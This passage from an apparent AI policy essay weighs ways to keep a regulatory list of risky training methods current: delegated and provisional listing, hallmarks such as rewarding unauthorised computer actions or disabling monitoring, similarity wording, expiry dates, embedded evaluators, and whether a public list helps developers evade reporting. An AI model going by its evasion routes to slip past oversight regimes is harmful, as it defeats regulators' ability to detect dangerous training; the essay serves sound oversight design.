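The listing delay is the time officials take to notice a pattern plus the time they take to list it. Suppose each takes nine months and the pattern lasts 24 months. If officials could list the pattern in one month, the total delay would be ten months and the unreported share would fall from 75% to 42%. If they also noticed it in three months, the share would fall to 17%.

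**Delegated updating** shortens the second part by letting an agency add entries without a new statute. The European Commission can already add high-risk uses to the AI Act's list this way, and must consider every year whether the list needs changing. California's lawmakers removed a similar power from SB 53 before passing it. Companies lose some certainty when an agency can extend their duties. The agency may also do nothing, as the Treasury did with the $10,000 cash threshold, so the law should require it to publish its reasons in any year it leaves the list unchanged.

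**Provisional listing** lets officials add an entry on reasonable suspicion and confirm or drop it later. They will sometimes list harmless patterns. If they list ten patterns that each produce 20 reports, and only four of the patterns prove dangerous, developers will have filed 120 reports about harmless ones. If each report is short, that is a small burden. The legal risk is greater, at least in the United States, where courts rejected tax entries that the IRS had adopted without public comment. An AI statute would have to expressly authorise temporary entries, and the agency would have to publish enough evidence to justify each one.

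**Generic hallmarks** avoid both parts of the delay because they can cover a pattern before officials know it exists. The confidentiality hallmark from tax law would be useless here, since nearly all leading developers keep their training methods secret. Better hallmarks might be that:

- the training rewards a model for acting on a computer system without permission
- the developer switches off its usual monitoring for a run
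- a partly trained model performs far better than the developer predicted from the computation used.

Developers would have to recognise these features themselves, and British tax promoters often failed to disclose schemes once disclosure became costly. The third hallmark could even discourage a developer from making careful predictions. A regulator would need audits or employees' reports to find the cases that developers did not report.

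**"Substantially similar" wording** prevents developers from avoiding a list entry by making a small change. Suppose an entry covers training that rewards a model for breaking into practice systems. A developer could instead train the model to imitate written records of another model's successful break-ins. The result might be much the same, so the wording should cover it. In the earlier example, this wording could capture the half of later use that moved to a variant, but not the use before the listing. However, a company that trains a defensive model on published accounts of old attacks would be unsure whether to report, and some companies would file to be safe.

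**Expiry dates** remove old entries that take up officials' time, though they do not make new ones appear sooner. Brundage and colleagues propose that the findings of AI audits state their assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one fails, and that major releases and serious incidents trigger a new review. A catalogue could treat its entries the same way, although someone would have to notice that an assumption had failed. Fixed dates are simpler but create regular work. A list of 40 entries that each last two years needs 20 renewals a year on average, and an understaffed agency could let a useful entry lapse. Each renewal would also give opponents another chance to remove the entry.

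Apart from hallmarks, these devices do little to shorten the time officials need to notice a pattern. IFP points out that much of the important information about automated research stays inside the companies. It gives the example of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers. The method has driven much recent progress, but outsiders still have a poor understanding of how its scale and scope affect what models can do. Officials could hardly write a precise entry for it from public information.

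People inside the companies could shorten this part of the delay. IFP wants the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to place staff at leading developers and to have a budget of at least $84 million a year. According to the Governor of California, the state's proposal would require independent testing at every stage of training and let the state see the evaluators' unredacted findings. CalMatters reports that the proposal would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, who may know about a new method well before it causes an incident.

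Access of this kind is expensive, and Wiblin warns that there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to examine every laboratory in depth. Evaluators who depend on a company for future work may also hesitate to report awkward findings. CalMatters quotes an employee of the testing organisation METR who described "soft pressure" to maintain good relationships with the laboratories. In response, the panel considers having the state assign evaluators, so that companies do not choose their own.

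### What a public list gives away

A public list shows developers what officials are not watching. A company that wanted to avoid reporting could choose an unlisted method, and its lawyers could cite the list as evidence that nobody considered the method risky.

But developers choose training methods mainly because they work. A company that gives up the best way to train a hacking model to avoid filing a short notice ends up with a weaker model. If another method works equally well, the list's wording on similar methods or a hallmark may cover it, and to escape reporting, a large run would also have to pass the compute threshold unnoticed. A secret list would be worse than a public one because companies could not tell what to report, as with the classified cyber benchmark.

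This reply is weaker for people who intend to misuse a model, since they will not report themselves whatever the list contains. A public list can still help businesses that deal with them. For example, a supplier of practice systems is more likely to recognise a suspicious order if it knows which kinds of training concern the authorities, though the law would also have to require it to report.

A detailed entry could also teach people how to build a dangerous model, for example by specifying the data and scoring rules that turn an ordinary language model into a skilled attacker. Drafters can avoid this by naming only a broad kind of data or task and an amount of computation, as the 2023 order did for biology. Such an entry reveals little, but it will cover more harmless runs than a precise one.
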